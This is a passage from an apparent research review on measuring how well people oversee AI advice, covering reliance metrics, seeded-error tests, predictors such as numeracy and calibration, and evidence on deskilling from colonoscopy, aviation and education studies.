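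*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced two ratios, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, to separate good switches to the AI's answer from bad ones. The ideal overseer scores 100 percent on both. Both ratios require the person to answer before seeing the AI's advice, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI or already agreed with it. For the same reason, they leave out cases where the person and the AI agree at the start. The ratios make most sense when the AI's errors have some pattern a person could notice. If the errors are purely random, the best policy is to always follow whichever is more accurate, the person or the AI.

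The two ratios should be reported separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance with a single score, which explanations raised by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that was not significant. The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell when it was wrong.

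Researchers also use different names for the same behavior. Schemmer and colleagues call switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one "correct AI reliance", while a rival scheme calls it "beneficial over-reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, found little research on whether they are valid across fields.

### Comparing a person with the best use of the same information

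All these measures score decisions in hindsight. If the AI had a 95 percent chance of being right and the overseer had a 60 percent chance, following the AI was the better choice even if the AI turned out to be wrong. The usual definition of appropriate reliance would count that choice as an error.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker. This imaginary person sees the case, the overseer's first answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer has the better expected result. The calculation uses four scores, shown here for Ana and Ben:

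- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer, whichever is better. Here it is 80 percent.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the evidence could in principle settle all 32 disagreements, it is 96 percent, because on the other 4 scans both answers were wrong.
- The constrained benchmark is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did. Ana followed it in 10 of the 32 disagreements. Had she chosen the best 10, she would have scored 64 + 10 + 16 = 90. Ben followed it in 24. At best, 16 of these would have been right, and he would have kept 8 right answers of his own, for a total of 88.
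- The actual score is 86 for both.

Two losses follow, each as a share of the possible gain from combining the person and the AI (96 − 80 = 16 points):

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Ana's reliance loss, from following the AI too rarely, is 6/16, or 0.38. Her discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong scans, is 4/16, or 0.25. Ben's reliance loss is 0.50, because he follows the AI too often, and his discrimination loss is 0.13. His smaller discrimination loss doesn't mean he reads the evidence better, because someone who follows the AI in three quarters of disagreements can lose less by choosing the wrong scans.

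The 96 percent benchmark is an upper limit because real evidence won't settle every disagreement. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

They applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would hardly have helped.

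In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from the human answers. Such an experiment can't show how well people combine their judgement with an AI's. A hospital planning a test could first check for this problem by comparing the baseline with the benchmark on a trial set.

### The dermatologist study

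Few seeded-error tests have used professionals. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience on 24 images of skin lesions. They rated each lesion on a slider from "definitely benign" (0) to "definitely malignant" (100), saw the AI's rating on the same scale, and could then change their own. They knew the AI was about 80 percent accurate, but not that the researchers had made it misclassify 5 of the 24 lesions.

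The AI barely changed the dermatologists' accuracy, which rose from 64 to 65 percent. They usually kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. Relative AI reliance was 10 percent (139 of 1,384 cases) and relative self-reliance was 86 percent (487 of 569).

Küper and colleagues' figures don't support their description of the difference between following correct and incorrect advice as "substantial". The average weight of advice was about 0.1 for both, and the difference was only a tenth of a standard deviation. The dermatologists even switched answers slightly more often when the AI was wrong. They switched in 14 percent of the cases where it contradicted a right answer with a wrong one, and in 10 percent of the cases where it corrected a wrong answer.

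The scoring rule explains some of this. A slider position between 41 and 60 counted as wrong, so a dermatologist lost the point by moving from right to unsure but gained nothing by moving from wrong to unsure. The seeded errors also fell on harder lesions. Before seeing any advice, the dermatologists correctly classified 51 percent of the lesions that the AI would misclassify and 67 percent of the others. Someone who can't classify a lesion alone has little chance of noticing that the AI got it wrong. Küper and colleagues had picked the lesions for the seeded errors at random and acknowledge that they didn't control for difficulty.

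Self-reported trust accounted for about 6 percent of the differences in how far the dermatologists moved towards the AI's advice. More experienced dermatologists trusted and followed the AI less, but it raised their accuracy by about as much as it did for those with five years' experience or less.

### When the advice appears

The timing of advice could matter as much as its content. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) varied the timing in three experiments. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, a task much like checking a passport. They were members of the public recruited online, not border officers. The AI was correct on 92.5 percent of the pairs.

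In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict alongside half of the pairs. For the other half, they had to press a key to see it, which they did about a quarter of the time. They followed the verdict more often when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. In the second experiment, people could ask for a similarity score. They tended to do so when they doubted the AI's verdict, and the score didn't improve their accuracy.

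In the third, 86 people judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict alongside, and 40 by answering first and seeing the verdict only if it contradicted them. Both kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant difference between them. When people answered first, they were right 93.2 percent of the time, slightly more often than the AI. When the AI contradicted them, they switched 59 percent of the time if it was right and 16 percent if it was wrong. These laypeople were much better than the dermatologists at switching when the AI was right, but they had an easier task and a more accurate AI.

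This experiment also shows why agreeing with a verdict doesn't prove that someone relied on it. When the verdict appeared alongside the photographs, 2.1 percent of all decisions matched a wrong verdict, and the researchers classed these as overreliance. But when people answered before seeing the verdict, 1.9 percent of their decisions still matched a wrong one. Many of the "overreliant" decisions may have been mistakes people would have made anyway.

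### Other ways a test can mislead

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's output makes their reliance on it measurable, but it also changes the job. A busy radiologist might normally read the AI's draft before looking closely at the scan, but the test makes them look at the scan first. The test can therefore overstate how much independent checking people do at work.

The evidence on how answering first affects decisions is mixed. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people follow the AI less after committing to an answer. But in their experiment, those people saw advice only when they disagreed with it, and across all pairs of photographs their final answers matched the AI's slightly more often. They also made more errors on the pairs where the AI was wrong (38 percent compared with 28), although there were only nine such pairs. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato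 and others on predicting re-arrests, which found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the AI's prediction immediately. A hospital can check for an effect by showing the advice immediately on some cases and comparing hit and false-alarm rates between the two formats, since neither rate requires a first answer.

Some experiments make the AI disagree with the person every time, which produces plenty of disagreements from few cases. Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, did this with 462 working adults, who each made six two-option judgements. Some received advice in a warm, understanding tone, which made them switch to the AI's answer more often, both when switching helped and when it hurt. But the AI was right only when the participant had been wrong, so its accuracy depended on theirs. Someone who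 was right 80 percent of the time worked with an AI that was right 20 percent of the time. As Mizrak and colleagues acknowledge, this design can't show whether people respond to an AI's accuracy. People who switched mostly when they had been wrong might simply have known which of their own answers were guesses.

The number of seeded errors is a compromise, because a realistic error rate produces too few errors to measure detection precisely. Kokje and colleagues kept the AI's natural error rate, which left three wrong verdicts in every 40 pairs. They say some comparisons lacked statistical power as a result. Even with 20 errors, Ana's hit rate of 70 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 48 to 86 percent.

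Too many errors in a test can change how people behave. Kokje and colleagues cite earlier work by Carragher and Hancock in which people adjusted their reliance to an algorithm's accuracy without being told what it was. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best cut-off for flagging an output is a likelihood ratio of 4 when 20 percent of outputs are faulty, but 19 when 5 percent are. Someone who adapts to a test with many errors will therefore flag outputs more readily there than at work. In theory d' is less affected, so a hospital could measure it with an error-rich set and learn about the cut-off by hiding a few errors in ordinary work. Someone would have to remove those errors before they reached a patient. Repeating such tests could also show whether skill changes over time.

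Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. If a designer puts a bleed on the wrong side of the head, a high hit rate is weak evidence that people would catch errors about small bleeds on blurred scans. It is safer to base test errors on ones the AI has actually made. The first answers show how hard each case is for people working alone.

Finally, there may be no right answer, or nobody may know it. *How to Test for Compliance* gives the example of fairness, which has several definitions that can't all hold at once. The hospital could use a panel's opinion instead, as the chest X-ray experiment did, but panels can be wrong. Planting a contradiction in a draft avoids this problem for the hit rate, because the designer knows the contradiction is wrong. The problem remains for false alarms, because the rest of the draft may contain errors nobody planted, and an overseer who catches one would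 be marked down unless a specialist reviews every flag.

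## Whether tests of general ability predict good oversight

A seeded-error test is expensive, and someone has to redo much of the work when the AI changes. A ten-minute numeracy test would cost almost nothing, and an employer could give it to every applicant. It could replace the longer test if its scores predicted well enough how many AI errors people go on to catch.

### What a test score has to do

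Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts job performance, and researchers usually express it as a correlation. Suppose a hospital hires only applicants who score in the top half on a test. If scores and job performance both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.3, about 60 percent of the people hired will perform in the top half of all applicants. At a correlation of 0.7, about 75 percent will, compared with 50 percent if the hospital hired at random. A strong test therefore improves a large intake, but many individual predictions will still be wrong, which is a problem if the aim is to certify a particular radiologist.

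In testing, reliability means consistency: the same person gets a similar score on another day or with other questions. (It has nothing to do with the reliability term in the Brier score.) Low reliability hides real relationships, roughly according to this formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the job measure)

The Berlin Numeracy Test has an internal consistency of 0.59. If the hospital's measure of oversight had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 between numeracy and oversight would show up as 0.3.

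Correlations also shrink when the people in a sample have similar abilities, which psychologists call range restriction. Radiologists have all passed the same hard exams, so their numeracy varies less than the public's. If their scores are half as spread out, a correlation of 0.7 in the public becomes about 0.44 among radiologists, even though the ability matters just as much. So results from the public probably overstate how well a test predicts oversight among professionals, and a weak correlation among professionals doesn't show that the ability is irrelevant.

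### The closest evidence comes from forecasting

Forecasters also deal in probabilities, and their judgements can eventually be checked against events. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 170 people recruited on Facebook a set of tests that produced 20 scores. The tests included the Berlin test, the Cognitive Reflection Test, abstract pattern puzzles, number series, vocabulary and updating a probability on new evidence. Another measured denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 in 100 as a better chance than 1 in 10 because 9 is bigger than 1.

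The same people made 15 forecasts about economics, politics and entertainment. For each one they gave several values, such as one that they thought the true figure was equally likely to fall above or below. Their average test score correlated −0.70 with their forecasting error, so people who did better on the tests tended to make smaller errors. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 forecasts, the correlation was −0.67. Test scores accounted for almost half the variation in forecasting error, far more than the 8 to 12 percent that the Berlin test alone explained on everyday risk questions.

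In *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) followed 743 forecasters for two years. The forecasters were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, but even within this group, cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness were key predictors of who did well.

### Choosing the next test as the person goes along

All the tests together took about 103 minutes. To shorten this, Merkle and colleagues treated each test like a single exam question and modelled the score a person should get on it:

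log-odds(expected score) = β + α × θ

Here θ is the person's general ability, measured in standard deviations from the average, β is how easy the test is, and α is how steeply scores rise with ability. An average person scores 50 percent on a test with a β of 0. If α is 1, someone one standard deviation above average should score 73 percent. If α is 0.2, they should score 55 percent, and ordinary luck would easily hide the 5-point difference from the average person's score.

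The adaptive procedure then works as follows:

1. Everyone starts with the test that reveals most about an average person.
2. The computer estimates θ from all the scores so far.
3. It picks the unused test that would reveal most about someone at that level, or most per minute.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the tests or the time run out.

Merkle and colleagues simulated adaptive testing by replaying the recorded scores of 146 participants; nobody in these studies has yet taken the adaptive version. Most people would have received the tests in much the same order, so a fixed short set would do nearly as well. One such set consisted of the denominator neglect tests, cognitive reflection, the Berlin test, vocabulary and number series. It took 17 minutes, and its correlation with forecasting error was −0.61. Adding two longer tests brought the time to 38 minutes and the correlation to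 −0.67.

Most of the tests measured weak candidates more precisely than strong ones. A measure of calibration on general-knowledge questions provided very little information about general ability (θ) at any level. But the model uses this one ability to represent performance on all the tests. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that a test that contributes little to θ may still capture a separate skill, and calibration could well be one.

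A longer project has since produced a one-hour test that mixes such tasks with real forecasting questions. According to its abstract, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* explains 75 percent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. Sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence, which is a good reason to test statistical reasoning specifically. According to a commentary of the same title in the newsletter Telling the Future, the cognitive tasks in an earlier version explained about 40 percent of the variance and the whole test explained more than 60, so the forecasting questions added a lot.

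Even this test would be risky as a pass-or-fail exam. Only two thirds of the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who set the pass mark there would have rejected a third of them. Tests are most useful when little else is known about a person. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu found in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) that past performance becomes the better predictor as results accumulate.

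### How much of this carries over to overseeing AI

An overseer needs some of the same skills as a forecaster, such as using base rates and updating on evidence. But the overseer starts with a finished answer, which may already have swayed them, rather than a question to answer with a number. Numeracy also won't help anyone see a bleed on a scan or notice that a summary left out a clause.

The forecasting correlations may also overstate how well the tests predict good oversight. The tests and the forecasts both required people to handle numbers carefully on an online form, so anyone who rushed would have done badly on both. Radiologists at work presumably differ less from one another in how carefully they work than people recruited on Facebook do.

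### Ability, calibration and who does well with an AI

The best evidence from an AI-assisted task comes from Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They asked 732 Americans to judge whether the people in 160 photographs were over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of them saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the person was over 21. Everyone also answered 14 abstract pattern questions as a measure of intelligence, and nobody received feedback.

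The AI was more accurate than about 94 percent of people working alone, and seeing its probabilities raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. Less able people gained more. Among people of equal ability, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more.

An employer will usually care more about how well people do with the AI than about how much they gain from it. The paper's regression implies the following accuracy for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait:

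| Ability without AI | Calibration | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | 70.1% | 75.5% |
| High | Poor | 69.8% | 72.4% |
| Low | Good | 62.2% | 71.9% |
| Low | Poor | 61.8% | 68.8% |

With the AI, less able people who knew their limits were almost as accurate as more able people who didn't. Calibration made almost no difference to accuracy without the AI, so it seems to matter specifically for using advice. With ability and calibration held equal, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the pattern questions, which measured intelligence, were 1.2 points more accurate without the AI but only about 0.2 points more accurate with it.

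This experiment mostly rewarded accepting good advice, and 68 percent of those who had the AI would have done better by copying it every time. Catching its errors is a different skill. More confident people did relatively worse when the AI was right, and less confident people did relatively worse when it was wrong. An organisation that mainly fears missed errors should therefore worry more about underconfident overseers, although about 80 percent of participants were overconfident.

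The evidence from professionals is weaker. In Martin's reanalysis of the 227 radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.5 percentage points from the AI. This equals the average gain, but both are small. The link was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration by expected calibration error, or in several other checks. Martin also co-wrote the paper by Caplin and colleagues, so an independent replication would be useful.

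### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is a person's tendency to enjoy hard thinking, which psychologists measure with a short questionnaire. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) summarises earlier research as linking high scores to less overreliance on wrong AI advice, though the detailed findings are less clear-cut.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographed meals and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These obstacles, called cognitive forcing functions, were meant to make participants think.

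When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time. With a forcing function they found it 27 percent of the time, still well short of the 49 percent that people managed with no AI. Buçinca and colleagues then split participants at the median need-for-cognition score and concluded that forcing functions mainly helped the high scorers. Their results for choosing the ingredient when the AI was wrong look like this:

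| Need for cognition | Suggestion shown immediately: right | Suggestion shown immediately: followed the AI | Forcing function: right | Forcing function: followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8% | 77% | 29% | 57% |
| Low | 9% | 50% | 26% | 37% |

High and low scorers on the questionnaire found the right ingredient about equally often, and forcing functions helped both groups. High scorers followed the AI when it was wrong more often than low scorers did, because low scorers more often made a mistake of their own instead. Forcing functions helped high scorers more only on the full two-part answer, where success rose from 2 to 11 percent for high scorers and from 3 to 6 percent for low scorers. Overall, high scorers got 44 percent of full answers right, compared with 23 percent for low scorers. The questionnaire would therefore have helped an employer find people who were good at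 the meal task, but not people who were much better at catching the AI's errors.

Later studies suggest that general ability helps with oversight, but they don't settle the question. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test and let them consult an AI that was sometimes wrong. The three experiments had more than 1,300 participants in total (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In one, accuracy was 25 points higher than without AI when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People with lower need for cognition and lower fluid intelligence deferred to the AI more.

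In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. People high in need for cognition were the best at resisting persuasion. But an overseer has to tell good advice from bad, and someone who resists everything rejects both. Without feedback, participants as a whole couldn't tell them apart. A chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and one that was always right 38 percent.

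The study closest to real oversight is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), in which 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of them with a planted error. Need for cognition was only marginally linked to accuracy. Actively open-minded thinking was strongly linked, apparently to *worse* accuracy, but that result is hard to trust because the statistical model ranks the experimental groups in nearly the reverse order of their raw accuracy and also reverses which tasks were harder. The model may have been predicting mistakes instead of correct answers, in which case open-minded people did better.

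### Numeracy and domain expertise

Nobody seems to have given people a numeracy test and then counted how many of an AI's errors they caught. The case for numeracy rests on forecasting, word problems about base rates, and the fact that someone who confuses a hit rate with the chance of a fault will misread the screen. A direct study wouldn't have to be huge. It would need about 85 overseers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, or about 190 for a correlation of 0.2. It would have to include people with low numeracy scores, because a narrow range of scores would weaken the observed correlation.

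Domain expertise has better support, at least if it means being good at the task without help. In the experiment by Caplin and colleagues, abler people gained less from the AI, but among equally calibrated people, the abler ones were still more accurate when using it. A professional qualification is a poor measure of this kind of skill. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of its positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. The overall rejection rate fell from 30 percent at first to 12 percent by the second year. These rates don't show whose decisions were correct, but the radiologists had the same kind of qualification throughout, so the hospital couldn't have used it to predict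 how any one of them would treat a flag.

### AI literacy: asking people or testing them

AI literacy means knowing what AI systems can and can't do, and being able to use them and judge their output. In questionnaires, people rate themselves on statements such as "I can tell when a chatbot's answer is unreliable". In performance tests, they answer questions that have right answers, such as why a chatbot might cite an article that doesn't exist.

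Self-ratings have been poor measures of related skills, such as reporting one's own reliance on an AI or judging its answers on a subject one claims to know. Caplin and colleagues also found that less able people tended to be worse calibrated. If the same is true of AI literacy, self-rating questionnaires will be least accurate for the people who most need training.

A performance test avoids that problem, but it measures knowledge about AI. Someone can explain why chatbots invent references and still not look up a reference that a chatbot gives them. An employer could reasonably use such a test to check whether a training course worked, but would need separate evidence before using it to decide who signs off medical reports.

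### A test battery that fits the evidence

No single test here could certify an overseer, but three together would cover most of the ground. The lengths are rough estimates.

| Test | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | 10 to 15 minutes | Find people who will misread probabilities and need training |
| Calibration, about 100 judgements | 30 to 60 minutes | Show whether a person is too sure or not sure enough on this kind of case |
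| Seeded errors, about 100 outputs | Half a day, in several sittings | Decide whether a person can oversee this particular system |

The numeracy test could combine the Berlin test with the denominator neglect tasks and a few problems about AI flags and base rates. Since its link with catching errors is unproven, a low score should lead to training rather than rejection.

The calibration test should use cases from the job. A general quiz could be misleading, because the intelligence analysts' miscalibration changed direction with the type of question. The first answers and confidence ratings in a seeded-error test also measure calibration, so a separate test is worth running mainly as an early screen, before anyone spends half a day on the full task.

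The seeded-error test should count the most, for the same reason that real forecasting questions improved the forecasting test. It needs repeating when the AI changes. Once an overseer has a record of checked decisions, that record should count more than any entry score.

Test-takers who use AI could invalidate the results of all these tests. The Berlin test's questions and answers are in print, and a time limit won't help because a chatbot can answer published numeracy questions in seconds. Asking people afterwards whether they used outside help is also weak protection. Jones and colleagues excluded one of 140 people from their first experiment for admitting to using outside sources, but others may have used them without admitting it. An employer would need new questions and a supervised room for the numeracy and calibration tests. In the seeded-error test, candidates should have whatever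 tools they will have at work, but they should also do some cases without AI.

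## Evidence on whether these abilities decline with AI use

An overseer who passes these tests when they start the job could do worse on them after two years of working with an AI. People usually call this deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, but they also use the word for changes that do not involve losing a skill.

If a hospital's radiologists miss more bleeds after it starts using an AI, there are four possible explanations, and each calls for a different kind of study. The radiologists may have lost a skill they once had. The younger ones may never have acquired it, because an AI marked the bleeds throughout their training. All of them may still be able to find bleeds but look less carefully when the AI is on. Or they may read scans as well as ever but no longer know how often they are right, so they overrule the AI on the wrong scans.

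| What may have happened | What would show it |
|---|---|
| People lost a skill | Tests without AI before and after a period of AI use, alongside a group that never used it, and another test some time after the AI is gone |
| People never acquired the skill | Beginners randomly assigned to learn with or without AI, then tested without it, preferably weeks later |
| People don't use the skill while the AI is present | The same people judging comparable cases with the AI on and off |
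| People lost accurate self-knowledge | Confidence and accuracy, both measured before and after AI use, alongside a comparison group |

### Looking less carefully while the AI is on

The clearest results concern skills that people still have but don't use. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The readers hadn't lost the ability to see these cancers, since they found most of them without help. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop in ordinary screening could be much smaller.

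A lapse like this should disappear when someone switches the AI off. Studies of colonoscopy have tested whether it does.

### The colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. It is a standard measure of a doctor's performance, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

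*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a detection AI in late 2021. The AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 AI-free examinations from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

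The study was observational and had no comparison group, so something other than the AI could have caused the drop, most obviously a change in the patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free appointments with people from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the centres introduced the AI. But they didn't know why 37 percent of the patients had come for an examination. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. This may be because the doctors had lost skill or because the patients had fewer adenomas.

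Other objections are weaker than they look. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, which rose mainly because screening had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have changed much less. Critics have also pointed out that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*). It still fell by about 20 percent, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the detection rate fell by much the same proportion. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

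The drop was also uneven across doctors. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall drop. The rate for the other 14 fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that rates fell most at the centres where they were highest at the start, as one would expect if some of those high rates had been partly luck.

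Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months and suggested that they might have changed their habits. In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who can rely on an AI to spot growths pay less attention to spotting and more to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel. The study did not record how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they were rushing or had lost skill. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the work as "hypothesis-generating".

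A Norwegian trial then tested how doctors performed after AI was removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) measuring 5 millimetres or more.

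| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors, who were still using the AI on other days, may have shown a temporary effect that fades once doctors stop using it.

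The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a true fall to about 23 percent. The AI hadn't helped these doctors, so they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning over the study's roughly two years, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), from the group behind a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, also reports that detection without AI did not decline. Doctors in that study used the AI for only some examinations, as in Poland, but three years is long enough for ordinary learning to offset a decline.

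Sánchez's October 2026 review treats clinical deskilling as an early signal from a single study and doesn't include the Norwegian trial. With that trial added, a lasting loss of skill looks less likely than a change in how people work while they routinely use AI. Hospitals should still take such a change seriously, because missing an adenoma is just as bad for the patient when the doctor had the skill to find it.

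### What automation did to pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for far longer than doctors have. According to Margondai and colleagues, a 2014 study by Casner and others found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened the cognitive skills they use to keep track of the aircraft's situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. The study also found that pilots' minds wandered more.

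Those are close to the skills an overseer needs, so a radiologist might remain good at spotting bleeds but get worse at noticing that the AI has failed. Studies of pilots disagree, however. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation also weakens manual flying skills.

### Learning with an AI at hand

New overseers face a different risk, because they may learn the job while an AI is already doing part of it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

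The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. The score gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code, as overseers of AI-written code must do. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from having to fix them.

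Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Four people who had it write all their code took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers might have learned more anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much people remembered later.

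By contrast, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) reports an experiment in which beginners who trained with a code generator later did about as well without it as beginners who had never had one. A week later they were slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant. During training, they had modified code by hand after the code-writing tasks, so they got regular practice that Shen and Tamkin's participants could avoid.

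The largest classroom experiment points the same way. Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. As PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes it, pupils in about fifty classrooms practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. Some had only their textbooks and notes, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a version that gave hints without revealing the answer. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results, compared with pupils who had no AI:

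| Type of help | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

Hints prevented the harm, and pupils did much better in the practice sessions, but they became no better at maths than they would have with ordinary practice. A manager who judged trainees by their AI-assisted work therefore could not tell how much they were learning.

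People can also learn more with AI help than with no help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports a study of 274 people in which those who worked through maths problems with help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for those who had no help.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. It treats one pattern in their practice records as a possible sign of AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had competed in the leading student contests. Among users who joined in the AI era and reached the main university contest, moving further towards the pattern was associated with better results without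 AI. The study can't establish cause, because people who lean on AI might have improved slowly anyway, and the contests admit only people who have already acquired the skill.

### Evidence closest to statistical reasoning

None of these experiments tested whether people got worse at using base rates or converting probabilities. The nearest evidence concerns fractions. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading. In the fraction experiments, some participants could ask GPT-5 for answers during the first 11 or 12 problems. They then lost access without warning, and everyone had to solve the last three problems alone.

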